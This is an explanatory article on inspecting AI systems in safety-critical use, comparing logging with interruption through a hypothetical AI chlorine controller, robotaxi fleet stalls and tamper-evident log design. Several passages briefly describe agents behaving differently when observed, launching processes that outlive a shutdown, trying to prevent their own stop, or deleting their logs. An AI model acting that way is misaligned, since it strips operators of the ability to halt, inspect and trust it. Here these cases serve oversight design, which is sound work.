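# Logging or interrupting: how to inspect AI systems in safety-critical use

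## What it means to inspect an AI system while it is in use

Inspecting an AI system while it is in use means examining its condition while people depend on it. The system may be driving a car, setting the dose of a chemical, or working through a long software task without a person approving each step. Testing before release differs because testers can let the system fail in a laboratory without harming anyone outside. When the system is in use, an inspector can record what it does and read the record, or stop all or part of the system and examine it.

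Logging and interruption are both older than AI. Aircraft carry flight recorders, and factories stop production lines for maintenance. The operator of an AI system, however, often does not know what a healthy internal condition would look like.

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires systems it classes as high-risk to support both logging and interruption. In the European Commission's text, *Article 12* requires that these systems allow events to be recorded automatically over their whole lifetime. *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing them be able to halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Neither article contains a rule for choosing between logging and interrupting in a given situation. Both duties apply to infrastructure such as the water supply only from 2 December 2027, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations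 for Critical Infrastructure*.

### Logging, monitoring and interrupting

Passive logging means recording a system's inputs, outputs and events without affecting its operation. For a self-driving car, the log might hold camera images, steering commands and each time a person took over. Real recorders meet this condition only approximately. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), an interview study on safety-critical machine learning, reports as one difficulty that the small computers built into machines have little spare capacity, so added monitoring can disrupt the timing the system depends on.

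*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) presents a stricter idea of passivity. Lu, a researcher at the Australian science agency CSIRO, describes "silent monitoring" of AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act over many steps. Records leave through a one-way channel. The recording system never queries the agent, changes its inputs or writes findings where the agent could read them. Lu proposes this for tests, where an agent that detects observation might behave differently, but the same conditions make a good checklist for any log described as passive.

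A monitor is a component, separate from the AI system, that judges records or signals while the system runs. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) recount in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers built monitors for ordinary machinery long before machine learning. Experts write down safety rules in advance, the monitor compares inputs, outputs and measured states with those rules, and a violation triggers a protective response. This works well when a sensor can measure what matters, but less well for the task that Dario and colleagues study, in which a neural network finds the runway in a camera image during landing. There is no simple second method for checking whether the network has found it. A monitor can immediately check what a person might not review until the following week, but its alarm still has to reach a person or mechanism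 with the power to act.

An interrupting inspection suspends all or part of a system's operation to examine it. In a partial suspension, the AI system may keep calculating while its outputs no longer control anything. A planned inspection interrupts the system at a set interval, whether or not anything looks wrong. An alarm-triggered interruption occurs because a monitor has signalled a possible fault.

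### Pausing, halting and shutting down

People use "stop" for several acts. Pausing suspends a system and keeps its state, so it can resume where it left off. Halting ends the operation. The system may start a new one later, but it cannot resume the old one. Shutdown removes the system's power or its access, for instance by cutting a network connection or cancelling the passwords it uses.

Official documents draw these distinctions more loosely, and sometimes more finely. The AI Act's "halt" could cover any of these acts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a graduated scale that runs from throttling (slowing the system down) through pausing and isolation to full termination. The difference between a pause and a shutdown matters to an inspector partly because it affects what evidence survives. A pause preserves the condition the system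 was in when something looked wrong, whereas a shutdown may wipe whatever the system held only in working memory, which could be what the inspector wanted to see.

Stopping an AI system also may not stop the processes it has started. Lu gives the example of an agent that launches a program, which keeps running after the agent ends. Someone could even have configured a program to start when the agent's regular signal disappears. To shut the system down properly, operators therefore have to find and cancel delegated work, scheduled tasks and permissions, and even then they may be unable to undo effects outside their reach.

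A safe state is a condition in which the system can remain without causing unacceptable harm. A saw is safe at standstill, but a robotaxi that stands still in moving traffic may be a hazard. The AI Act requires a halt in a safe state but doesn't specify what counts as one. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) finds that most rules of this kind have the same gap and also don't specify who may order the stop or when.

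### A water plant

In an invented example, a town's water plant has bought an AI controller that sets the dose of chlorine in the drinking water. All numbers about the plant are also invented. The vendor supplies the controller as a sealed product, so the operator cannot see inside it. Each day the operator sees the dose that the controller has set and ten readings of the water. If the readings are evenly spaced, they come 2 hours and 24 minutes apart.

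Chlorine kills microbes at the treatment plant, and the residue keeps protecting the water in the pipes. *Multiple Statistical Model Ensemble Predictions of Residual Chlorine in Drinking Water* gives a recommended range of 0.2 to 5 milligrams per litre. Below that range, microbes tend to grow back. Overdosing produces harmful by-products. Research reviewed by Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026) in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* links raised levels of these by-products with bladder, liver and colon cancers, though only as a correlation.

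The right dose is also hard to judge from the plant, because a dose that looks right where the water leaves the plant can be too low at the last house. *How Effective is Model Predictive Control in Real-Time Water Quality Regulation?* (2020) explains that utilities in the United States must keep a detectable residue throughout the network, and that this is hardest at the far ends, where the water is oldest.

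Research has come fairly close to such a controller but has not put one in charge of a town's water. Monsia and colleagues evolved neural networks that control chlorine injection at five points in a water network every five minutes, based on chlorine levels at 17 places and flow measurements in two pipes. They worked only in simulation, because nobody can experiment on a water system that people are drinking from. Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *GVFs in the Real World*, worked with a real drinking-water plant, but their system only predicted sensor values and did not control the plant.

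It is unclear whether the AI Act would treat the hypothetical controller as high-risk. Only "safety components" of the water supply qualify. The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* include an AI pressure sensor and a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water, but no dosing controller.

### Three kinds of hidden state

Hidden state is the part of a system's condition that the inspector cannot read directly and must infer. At the water plant, nearly everything of interest is hidden, for reasons different enough to need different remedies.

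The plainest reason is lack of access. The operator may have bought a product it can't open, or the model may run on a vendor's computers and send back only its answers. Somebody could read the model's internal numbers, but the operator isn't allowed to. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) notes that companies assembling autonomous systems often take their learned components from third parties. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies for operators of industrial equipment, raises similar concerns. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and the vendor may not tell the owner about functions that make outside connections or change normal engineering procedures. The remedy is mostly contractual, and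 an operator has the most leverage before signing. CISA advises buyers to demand details of how the AI is embedded, notice when the vendor finds that it can act wrongly, and the ability to switch AI features off.

If the vendor gave the operator access to the system's internals, the operator would probably find a neural network, a program made of many simple units whose connection strengths are set by training on examples. For each input, every unit produces a number called its activation. The operator could print all the activations and still learn little, because no engineer gave the units their meanings and no value is labelled "dose too low". Dario and colleagues judge safety rules written in terms of activations to be "opaque and uninformative from a system safety perspective". CISA regards it as an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions would be adequate for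 industrial control.

The third kind of hidden state is outside the computer, in the water. "The system" here means the controller together with the process it controls. Sensors at the plant that Janjua and colleagues studied produce 480 values every second, far more than the invented operator gets, yet the team concluded that capturing the plant's true state is "likely impossible". The river water depends on winter snow across the watershed, erosion of the riverbed, and what farmers upstream put on their fields. A fire in town can suddenly raise demand. Placing sensors on all of this would be impractical, and the existing sensors get dirty and drift until someone cleans them. In the simulations of Monsia and colleagues, contamination enters the pipes at times and places that the controller cannot sense directly. This state is hidden from both the AI system and the inspector, so even a perfectly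 readable controller could be wrong for reasons that appear nowhere inside it.

What an inspector learns by stopping a system depends on the type of system and the fault. An operator who pauses a sealed controller still cannot see inside it, but can feed it old readings and compare the doses it produces. Pausing a neural network holds its activations still but does not make them easier to interpret. If the problem is a fouled sensor, someone with a sampling bottle may learn more in ten minutes than from the whole log, and may not need to stop the controller.

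### Alarms that are wrong or late

Because a monitor has to infer so much, it will sometimes be wrong. A false alarm is an alarm raised when there is no fault, and a missed fault is a fault that raises no alarm. Detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and the alarm.

Adjusting a monitor to miss fewer faults can also make it raise more false alarms. If the water plant's monitor sounds whenever a reading falls below 0.2 milligrams per litre, raising the threshold to 0.3 would give earlier warning of a slow decline, but the alarm would also sound on days when the reading was slightly low and the water was safe. (Both settings are invented.) *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes judging a monitor by the safety it adds, the hazards that remain despite it, and how much it reduces the system's availability, or ability to do its job. Missed faults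 add to the remaining hazards, and false alarms that interrupt the system reduce its availability. False alarms can also make the system less safe, since CISA warns that they distract operators and can lead to further human error.

However good a monitor is, it cannot detect a fault before the next reading. With ten evenly spaced readings a day, a fault that begins just after one reading goes undetected for 2 hours and 24 minutes. An operator who waits for a second bad reading before believing the first may not respond until 4 hours and 48 minutes after the fault begins. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* requires the warning to come early enough for the system or its user to act on the danger. The detection delay and the time needed to respond must together be shorter than the time the fault takes to hurt someone.

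### What a log can do and what a stop can do

Logging takes few resources and barely disturbs the system, but it prevents nothing unless someone reads the log in time and acts. Perez describes a case that illustrates this, though it involved no AI. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Surveillance video recorded riders passing him for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button beside them, before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later.

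Interrupting an AI system can prevent harm, and it allows tests that nobody would run while the system is in service. It also makes the system unavailable, and a needless stop can do damage. Perez notes that a rider who presses an escalator's stop button without cause may injure the people standing on it.

Perez examined 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found no stop in roughly eighty percent of them. Two language models classified the incidents, so the figure depends on how well they interpreted reports that may not mention every intervention. Where a stop was possible but absent, Perez found that the problem in cases involving physical harm or agents was mostly technical, because the system gave people no adequate means of stopping it. If that is right, buyers have to make sure at the time of purchase that a system can be interrupted, because an operator who discovers a fault while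 it is running may have no way to pause it.

For the invented water plant, logging means keeping the ten daily readings and the doses. This takes little effort, but if nobody checks the log until Monday, the town has already drunk the weekend's water. CISA warns that when AI directly controls equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Interrupting means taking the controller out of service and testing it while a person at a valve or a fallback controller sets the dose. A fallback controller is a simpler, better-understood controller that takes over when the AI system is suspended. The town still needs chlorine during the inspection, and a gap in dosing can cause the harm that the operator stopped the controller to prevent.

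## Working out what a stop would cost

The water plant's operator has to know how a stop would affect the town before choosing a monitor that can trigger one. A monitor that raises a false alarm every month is acceptable if a stop does almost no damage, but it may do more harm than the faults it catches if each stop leaves the far end of the town short of chlorine. Stops also take several forms, and one form may damage a system that another leaves unharmed.

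### How machines stop

Machine builders classify stops by what happens to the power, using categories from IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from the robot maker's manual, summarizes them. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on.

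Cutting a machine's power carries a risk, because the machine can then no longer control its own movement. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a robot arm in a category 0 stop can leave its programmed path because every joint brakes as fast as it can, whereas in a category 1 stop it stays on the path. Other machines coast for a while, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users to keep people out of the area until the machine has stopped moving.

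Category 2 would often suit an inspector best, since a machine that still has power can hold its position and resume from there. But *Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, rules it out for shutdowns in the event of danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode. Kollmorgen, which makes motors and drives, tells builders to choose the category by evaluating the risks of the particular machine, and says that resetting the stop must not create a hazard.

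These categories describe power to moving parts, and they work best where the hazard ends when the movement does, as with a robot arm. A category 0 stop of a chlorine pump at a water plant would cause harm, because water keeps flowing to the town after the pump stops. The equivalent of category 1 would be for staff to start a fixed dose, check that the pump is delivering it, and then disconnect the AI controller. In a rough equivalent of category 2, the controller would keep calculating doses, but its output would no longer control the pump.

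### Escalators, process plants, railways and AI agents

Perez instead sorts stops by how much someone has to know and arrange to stop a system safely. The escalator is the simplest case. The hazard is visible, anyone may press the button, and pressing it generally makes people safer. Even so, Perez found that Washington's transit authority used two kinds of stop. A "glide stop" for ordinary halts brought the steps to rest gently within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres), while the emergency stop took effect immediately.

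Abruptly stopping a process plant, such as a refinery, can suddenly release heat, pressure and reactive material that are kept under control while it runs. Trained operators therefore have to shut it down in a set order, with automatic valves and relief systems as backup. Many plants are also designed to move towards a safe state if they lose power or a signal. This works only because engineers chose that state in advance and made sure the plant could reach it on its own.

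On a railway, a stopped train may be hit by the train behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the guard of a stopped train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. Where a train stops matters too. On current carriages, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform and let people off there.

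Perez's last type is agentic AI. An agent may run across a model, several software tools, cloud services and other companies' computers. The developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of it, which can leave the other parts running. Perez adds that a capable agent, unlike a train or a reactor, may also try to prevent the stop.

Stopping gets harder across the four types, but Perez cautions against reading them as a simple ranking. A railway stop is not necessarily harder than a plant shutdown; the plant needs steps in the right order, while the railway needs coordination between places. A designer's worst mistake here is probably to assign a system to the wrong type. Stopping the chlorine controller is like shutting down a process plant, even though a sealed box with an off switch looks more like an escalator. A designer could make the same mistake with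 a driverless taxi, because a car at rest seems unable to hurt anyone.

### The minimal risk condition of a driverless car

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it cannot or should not finish a trip. This usually means coming to a standstill, at the roadside if the car can get there. At level 4, the car has to reach this condition without relying on a human to take over.

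A minimal risk condition can still be very dangerous. For a car that has lost half its sensors on a motorway, stopping in its lane may be the least risky option left. Bryant Walker Smith has argued for four years that the standard needs a minimum level of safety, below which no state counts as a minimal risk condition. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* offers a practical test. If a car waiting for remote help pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, he would arguably class it as level 3, the level at which a car may still depend on a person. Three incidents show what can happen without a minimum level of safety.

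On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Cars from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. The request acts as a blocking check, one that must finish before an action may take effect, so the car waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company says it introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

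Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that the first signals failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. The company suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. It reports that between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In over 96 percent of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest staff or others had to fetch it. Waymo points out that some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion, so the total overstates the trouble at dark signals.

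Much of the harm fell on other people. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the fleet in the area had only 829 cars, so the figure appears to count stops. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". This is compatible with SFCTA's account, but even a small number of blocked ambulances is a serious harm. Nobody outside the company can work out the total, because Waymo declined at a city hearing in March 2026 to disclose how long its disabled cars had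 obstructed traffic.

At about nine in the evening on 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped across Wuhan. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* describes cars standing in the middle lane of an elevated ring road as traffic passed on both sides. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, citing Reuters, reports that the doors opened but some passengers were afraid to get out and called the police. Police reported no injuries. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) mentions minor collisions.

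Police gave the preliminary cause as a system malfunction, and Baidu had still not published an explanation five months later. A Chinese column, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), asserts that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy of stopping on the spot. The column cites no official finding, so this remains unconfirmed. If it is right, the cars behaved as designed. Loss of signal triggered a default state, as in a refinery, but a car cannot safely stay stopped on a ring road. The same column describes a draft Chinese national standard that would require cars to handle a lost connection with their on-board systems instead of relying on remote staff.

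Baidu also lost its Wuhan service for about four months because of the stop. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that rides returned in August only in some outer districts. The stop affected competitors too. China stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles after the incident, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*.

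In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged the person along the road as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, as Perez recounts, and the company eventually stopped operating, according to a report carried by Cyprus Mail.

Pulling over is normally the better way to stop, and the passengers on Wuhan's ring road would have been much safer at the roadside. But after its collision, the Cruise car would have done the least harm by staying where it was. A rule that ranks the kerb above the traffic lane should therefore apply only when nobody is under the car or against it. Moving to a safe position can itself cause harm, which a designer will miss by assessing only the final position.

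### When a whole fleet stops at once

A single robotaxi standing at a junction for two minutes is a nuisance, and drivers go round it. An operator could estimate the yearly cost of a cautious monitor by multiplying the cost of one such stop by the expected number of stops, but only if the stops are independent. In San Francisco and Wuhan they were correlated, because one event affected many cars that ran the same software and depended on the same support.

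Cars that stop at the same time wait much longer in total than cars that stop separately. Suppose a remote worker needs one minute to get a stopped car moving. If 100 cars stop on 100 different days, their total wait is 100 minutes. If all 100 stop together and one worker is on duty, the first car waits one minute, the second two minutes, and the last 100 minutes. The total for n cars is n(n+1)/2, or 5,050 minutes for 100 cars, about fifty times as much. Ten workers would reduce it to 550 minutes. With a fixed number of workers, doubling the number of cars roughly quadruples the total wait.

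A stop can go worse for a real fleet than this formula predicts. Smith noticed in images from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free certain cars first. He suspects that this is hard for companies that treat each car as independent. He adds that if the outage had taken down all wireless communication, the cars could not have received remote help. Philip Koopman, a computer-engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in Cyprus Mail, called the blackout "a shot across the bow" compared with an earthquake. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size.

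Waymo has since addressed the cause of the queue by letting its staff mark a region as blacked out, so that the cars there send fewer requests. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports a company manager's statement at the March hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. This should prevent the same jam, but it removes a human check when junctions are unusually dangerous. The 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage without that check, but Waymo has not published how many of those crossings a person had confirmed first.

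Correlation can also be a reason to stop everything. If every car runs the same software, a fault in one is probably a fault in all, and the harm of carrying on also grows with the fleet. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator grounded the whole type in March 2019, before anyone had established the cause. A fleet needs a planned sequence for stopping, as a refinery does. The regulator's order let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing". On the evening of the blackout, Waymo similarly told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

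### Listing the states and pricing them

An operator can work out most of the consequences of a stop on paper, before buying a monitor. The operator lists the states the system could be in after someone becomes suspicious, then estimates the harm each state causes, how long it can last, and how it affects other people.

Four states cover most cases:

- **Continue:** the system runs as before, perhaps with closer watching.
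- **Restrict:** it keeps working, but with fewer powers or in fewer places.
- **Controlled stop:** it hands over or winds down in a set order.
- **Abrupt stop:** it ceases at once.

Operators easily overlook the harm of letting a faulty system continue, because continuing requires no decision, but the system does harm every day it runs. When people know which part of the system is at fault, restricting its use is often the least harmful response. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo suspended driving on interstate highways across the United States after several incidents there but kept its taxis running on local roads. Restriction helps much less against a hidden fault, since nobody knows what to restrict.

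Each situation in which a stop could occur should have its own list, because a car at the kerb has different options from a car on a ring road. For each state, the harm has three parts: the harm from entering it, the harm for each hour or day it lasts, and the harm from leaving it. The harm in the Cruise case came from entering the state. Baidu's four months without a service in Wuhan are an example of harm that builds up while the state lasts.

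How long a state can last should have its own column, because some stops are safe only for a few hours. Perez describes a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil, which its engineer parked overnight in July 2013 on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut down its engine, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure slowly leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. The stop itself had gone well, but it relied on compressed air that somebody else could unknowingly switch off. An operator should therefore record what each state depends on and who could interrupt it.

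Effects on others, the last item on the list, are the easiest to underestimate. A stopped robotaxi can affect its passenger, the driver behind, and a patient waiting for an ambulance on the other side of the junction. The operator should estimate these effects for one stop, for ten at once and for the whole fleet. Rehearsals help if they are large enough. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked during smaller outages, but that experience did not show what would happen when a third of a city lost power.

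### The water plant's figures

In the invented example, the operator measures harm in units, each equal to the harm a hidden fault causes in one day by making the controller dose wrongly. A controlled hand-over to fixed dosing causes 2 units of harm. An abrupt halt, which leaves the water without fresh chlorine until somebody restarts the pump, causes 10.

| State | What happens to the chlorine | Invented cost | How long it can last | Effect on the town |
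|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | The AI controller sets the dose | 1 unit a day if a fault is hidden, otherwise none | Until someone finds the fault | People drink wrongly dosed water without knowing it |
| Restrict | The controller sets the dose within limits fixed by staff | Not priced | While the limits still suit the water | Large errors become impossible, small ones continue |
| Controlled stop | Staff start a fixed dose, then disconnect the controller | 2 units per hand-over | While the water and demand stay close to what staff assumed | Some houses may get slightly too much or too little |
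| Abrupt stop | Dosing ceases | 10 units per halt | Only until the chlorine already in the pipes runs low | The far ends of the network lose protection first |

The 2 units are for a short inspection and cover the staff's time, the chance of a mistake during the change-over, and the poorer fit of a fixed dose, which isn't adjusted as the water changes. If the river changes or a large fire raises demand, a fixed dose may become worse than the fault the operator is looking for.

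Suppose a fault is certainly present and an inspection would find and fix it. A controlled stop then does less harm than continuing if the fault would otherwise have lasted more than two further days. For an abrupt halt, the threshold is ten days. The operator will rarely be certain that there is a fault, so they have to multiply the harm of continuing by the probability of one. With a one-in-four chance of a fault that would last another 12 days, the expected harm of continuing is 0.25 × 12 = 3 units. That justifies a controlled stop, which does 2 units of harm, but not an abrupt halt, which does 10.

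But the margin is thin. If the inspection would find only half of all faults, it prevents 1.5 units of harm on average and causes 2, so the operator should leave the controller running and look for a better test. The answer also reverses if the hand-over actually causes 4 units of harm. Nobody can measure the harm of slightly wrong chlorine to the nearest unit, so when two reasonable estimates give opposite answers, the operator cannot use the figures to decide.

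If a monitor raises one false alarm a month and each leads to a controlled hand-over, the false alarms cost 24 units a year. If each causes an abrupt halt instead, they cost 120 units a year, as much as a fault that stays hidden for four months. Preparing a fallback controller and practising the hand-over would save 8 units at every stop, whichever monitor the plant uses, even if the operator finds one with fewer false alarms.

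## Choosing what to log

Every stop does some harm, so an operator will usually want to learn what they can from records before stopping the system. They have to decide what to record before they know which faults will occur, because they can't go back and take a measurement they missed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the public draft of an international standard on logging in AI systems, notes that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until the system is running.

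### What an investigator needs

Suppose the chlorine controller at the invented water plant halves the dose one afternoon, and the next morning a sample from the far end of town contains too little chlorine. The sensor may have sent a false reading, or the reading may have been correct and the controller's response wrong. The vendor may have changed the software overnight. An employee may have set the dose by hand. A log that holds only the doses is compatible with all of these explanations, so the investigator needs more:

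| Record | At the water plant | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Each reading, as the sensor sent it and as the controller received it | A bad sensor looks like a bad decision |
| Outputs | The dose the controller ordered and the dose the pump delivered | A stuck pump looks like a controller fault |
| Model and configuration | Software version, target chlorine level, dose limits | Nobody connects the fault with an update |
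| Timing | When the sensor measured, the controller decided and the pump acted | Cause and effect may appear in the wrong order |
| Random seed | The starting number from which the computer generates random choices | A replay makes different choices |
| Tool calls | Requests to other programs, such as a demand forecast, and their answers | Part of the information behind the decision is missing |
| Human overrides | Who changed the dose, when and why | A person's decision looks like the controller's |

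The exact version can be hard to identify if the vendor runs the model on its own computers, because the vendor can change the model and keep the name. A hash solves this if the vendor will supply one. It is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends giving training data and training runs identifiers too, so that an engineer can trace an input that causes bad behaviour to the data the model learned from. With a sealed product, the vendor could do this but the plant's operator could not.

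If a controller takes earlier readings into account, its output depends on its stored state as well as the current reading. The log should therefore include occasional checkpoints, which are saved states from which someone can resume, replay or copy a run. Without them, an investigator has to start the replay from the last time the controller was switched on.

Logs tend to be weakest on what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs concentrate on inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors, although many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody exercised. The paper doesn't measure this, but the water plant shows why it is plausible. If an employee sees a low-chlorine alarm and dismisses it, the dose doesn't change, so a log of dose changes has no record of the event. The operator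 should record which alarms appeared on the screen and what the staff did about them, including when they did nothing.

### Why a replay can fail

In a replay, the investigator feeds the recorded inputs to the same version of the system and compares the new output with the recorded one. If the outputs match, the investigator can change one input at a time to see which ones the decision depended on. If the vendor can supply a second copy of a sealed controller, the investigator can do this without interrupting the one in service.

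The outputs may not match even when the log is complete. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep many more digits, but a neural network performs millions of additions, and the chips that run it often divide up this work in a way that changes the order from run to run. Recording the seed does not help, because the seed fixes only the random choices.

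An investigator can allow for variation between replays by running the same input several times. If the dose varies by 0.01 milligrams per litre between replays (an invented figure), a difference of 0.01 from the recorded dose is within the normal variation, while a difference of 0.3 suggests that the version, settings or inputs were not the same. This test works less well for a system that writes text or code, because one different word early on can lead to a completely different continuation.

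Missing sensor data is a more ordinary obstacle. A gap in the record might mean that the sensor had failed, that the connection had dropped, or that nobody had installed a sensor there. European Union rules require event data recorders, the devices that save data about a car crash, to store the fact if a sensor has failed. Compression causes a less visible gap. If the recorder compresses camera images to save space, the neural network receives slightly different images during replay than it did originally.

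The world also changes between the decision and the replay. An AI agent may have read a web page that has since been rewritten. The replay can use the stored page, but if the agent requests a page it didn't read in the original run, the log won't contain it. Similarly, once a replayed controller at the water plant sets a different dose, the later readings in the log no longer apply, because they came from water that received the original dose. A replay can therefore test a single decision fairly well, but it cannot establish how the whole day would have gone without the fault. For that, the investigator needs a simulation of the water network, which introduces its own errors.

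### Continuous recording and rolling buffers

The plant's ten daily readings take up so little space that the operator can keep them all for years. The choice is harder for a machine with cameras. Suppose a driverless vehicle produces 2 megabytes of sensor data a second and its operator keeps the data for six months (both figures are invented). Continuous recording would produce about 173 gigabytes a day, so six months of data would take up about 32 terabytes for each vehicle.

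A rolling buffer needs much less storage than continuous recording. The recorder keeps only the last few seconds or minutes, constantly overwriting the oldest data. When a trigger occurs, such as hard braking, it copies the buffer to permanent storage and continues recording for a short while. At 2 megabytes per second, keeping 60 seconds around each of ten triggers a day takes 10 × 60 × 2 = 1,200 megabytes. Continuous recording would take 144 times as much.

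The drawback is that a fault that triggers nothing leaves no detailed record. The ten saved minutes make up 0.7 percent of the day, and the data on anything that goes wrong in the other 99.3 percent is overwritten within a minute or so. The buffer is also poorly suited to slow faults. If a camera loses focus over a month and the vehicle then brakes too late, the buffer holds the last half-minute before the braking and nothing from the weeks when somebody could have cleaned or replaced the camera.

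Choosing triggers is hard even for crashes, which are violent and fairly easy to define. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a paper by the associations of vehicle makers and their suppliers, examines triggers for lorries and buses under new rules for automated driving. The associations regard three of them as unreliable signs of a crash: the vehicle's last stop, the activation of a safety system, and sudden deceleration, which they also consider too sensitive for a recorder that has to store detailed data over several months. The associations have an interest in fewer triggers because their members would have to build and pay for the recorders, but the technical point is sound, since each needless trigger uses up storage that may be needed for a real crash.

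The length of the window matters as well. The United Nations adopted the rules in June 2026 as Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation. An April 2026 proposal, also listed there, would make camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. Those 14 seconds should cover most of a collision, but they would not be enough to explain why a Waymo car stood at a dark junction for two minutes during the San Francisco blackout.

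A buffer may also be lost in the event it is meant to record. European Union rules for event data recorders define capturing data as holding it in temporary, volatile storage, which loses its contents when the power fails. A crash that cuts the power can therefore erase the buffer unless the recorder has enough reserve power to finish copying it.

A designer can combine the two methods. A thin log runs all the time and records a few numbers a second, such as speed, steering angle and which sensors are working. If it writes, say, 1 kilobyte a second, it adds only 86 megabytes a day. A rolling buffer supplies detailed data from just before and after each trigger. The recorder should also save some minutes chosen at random, because these are the only detailed records that don't depend on someone having foreseen the fault.

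Recording a few random minutes a day can capture faults that set off no trigger. Suppose such a fault shows in 1 percent of all minutes. Ten random minutes a day have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent, chance of including it on a given day, and a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, chance over thirty days. The samples take up another 1.2 gigabytes a day. Someone still has to recognize the fault in the recording, and the samples will almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once a year.

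### Protecting the record

A log is weak evidence if the system it describes could have changed it. An AI agent with permission to delete files could delete its own log just to clear disk space. An employee or a vendor may have stronger reasons to alter an entry after an accident.

The first protection is a separate write path. The recorder receives data over its own connection, with its own password, and the AI system has no permission to change the stored data. At the water plant, the recorder should take readings directly from the sensor and measure the dose with a flow meter on the pump. If it relies on the controller's report instead, a single fault in the controller can corrupt both the dose and the log.

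The operator should also use append-only storage, which accepts new entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones before a set date. This works only if the storage company or the administrator has set it up properly. Someone who controls the storage itself may be able to replace the whole log.

A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If e₅ is the fifth entry and H is the hash function, the computer calculates h₅ = H(e₅, h₄), then h₆ = H(e₆, h₅), and so on. If someone later changes the dose in entry 5 from 0.5 to 1.5 milligrams per litre, the recalculated h₅ no longer matches the value stored with entry 6, and anyone who checks the chain can see where it breaks. Removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain in the same way.

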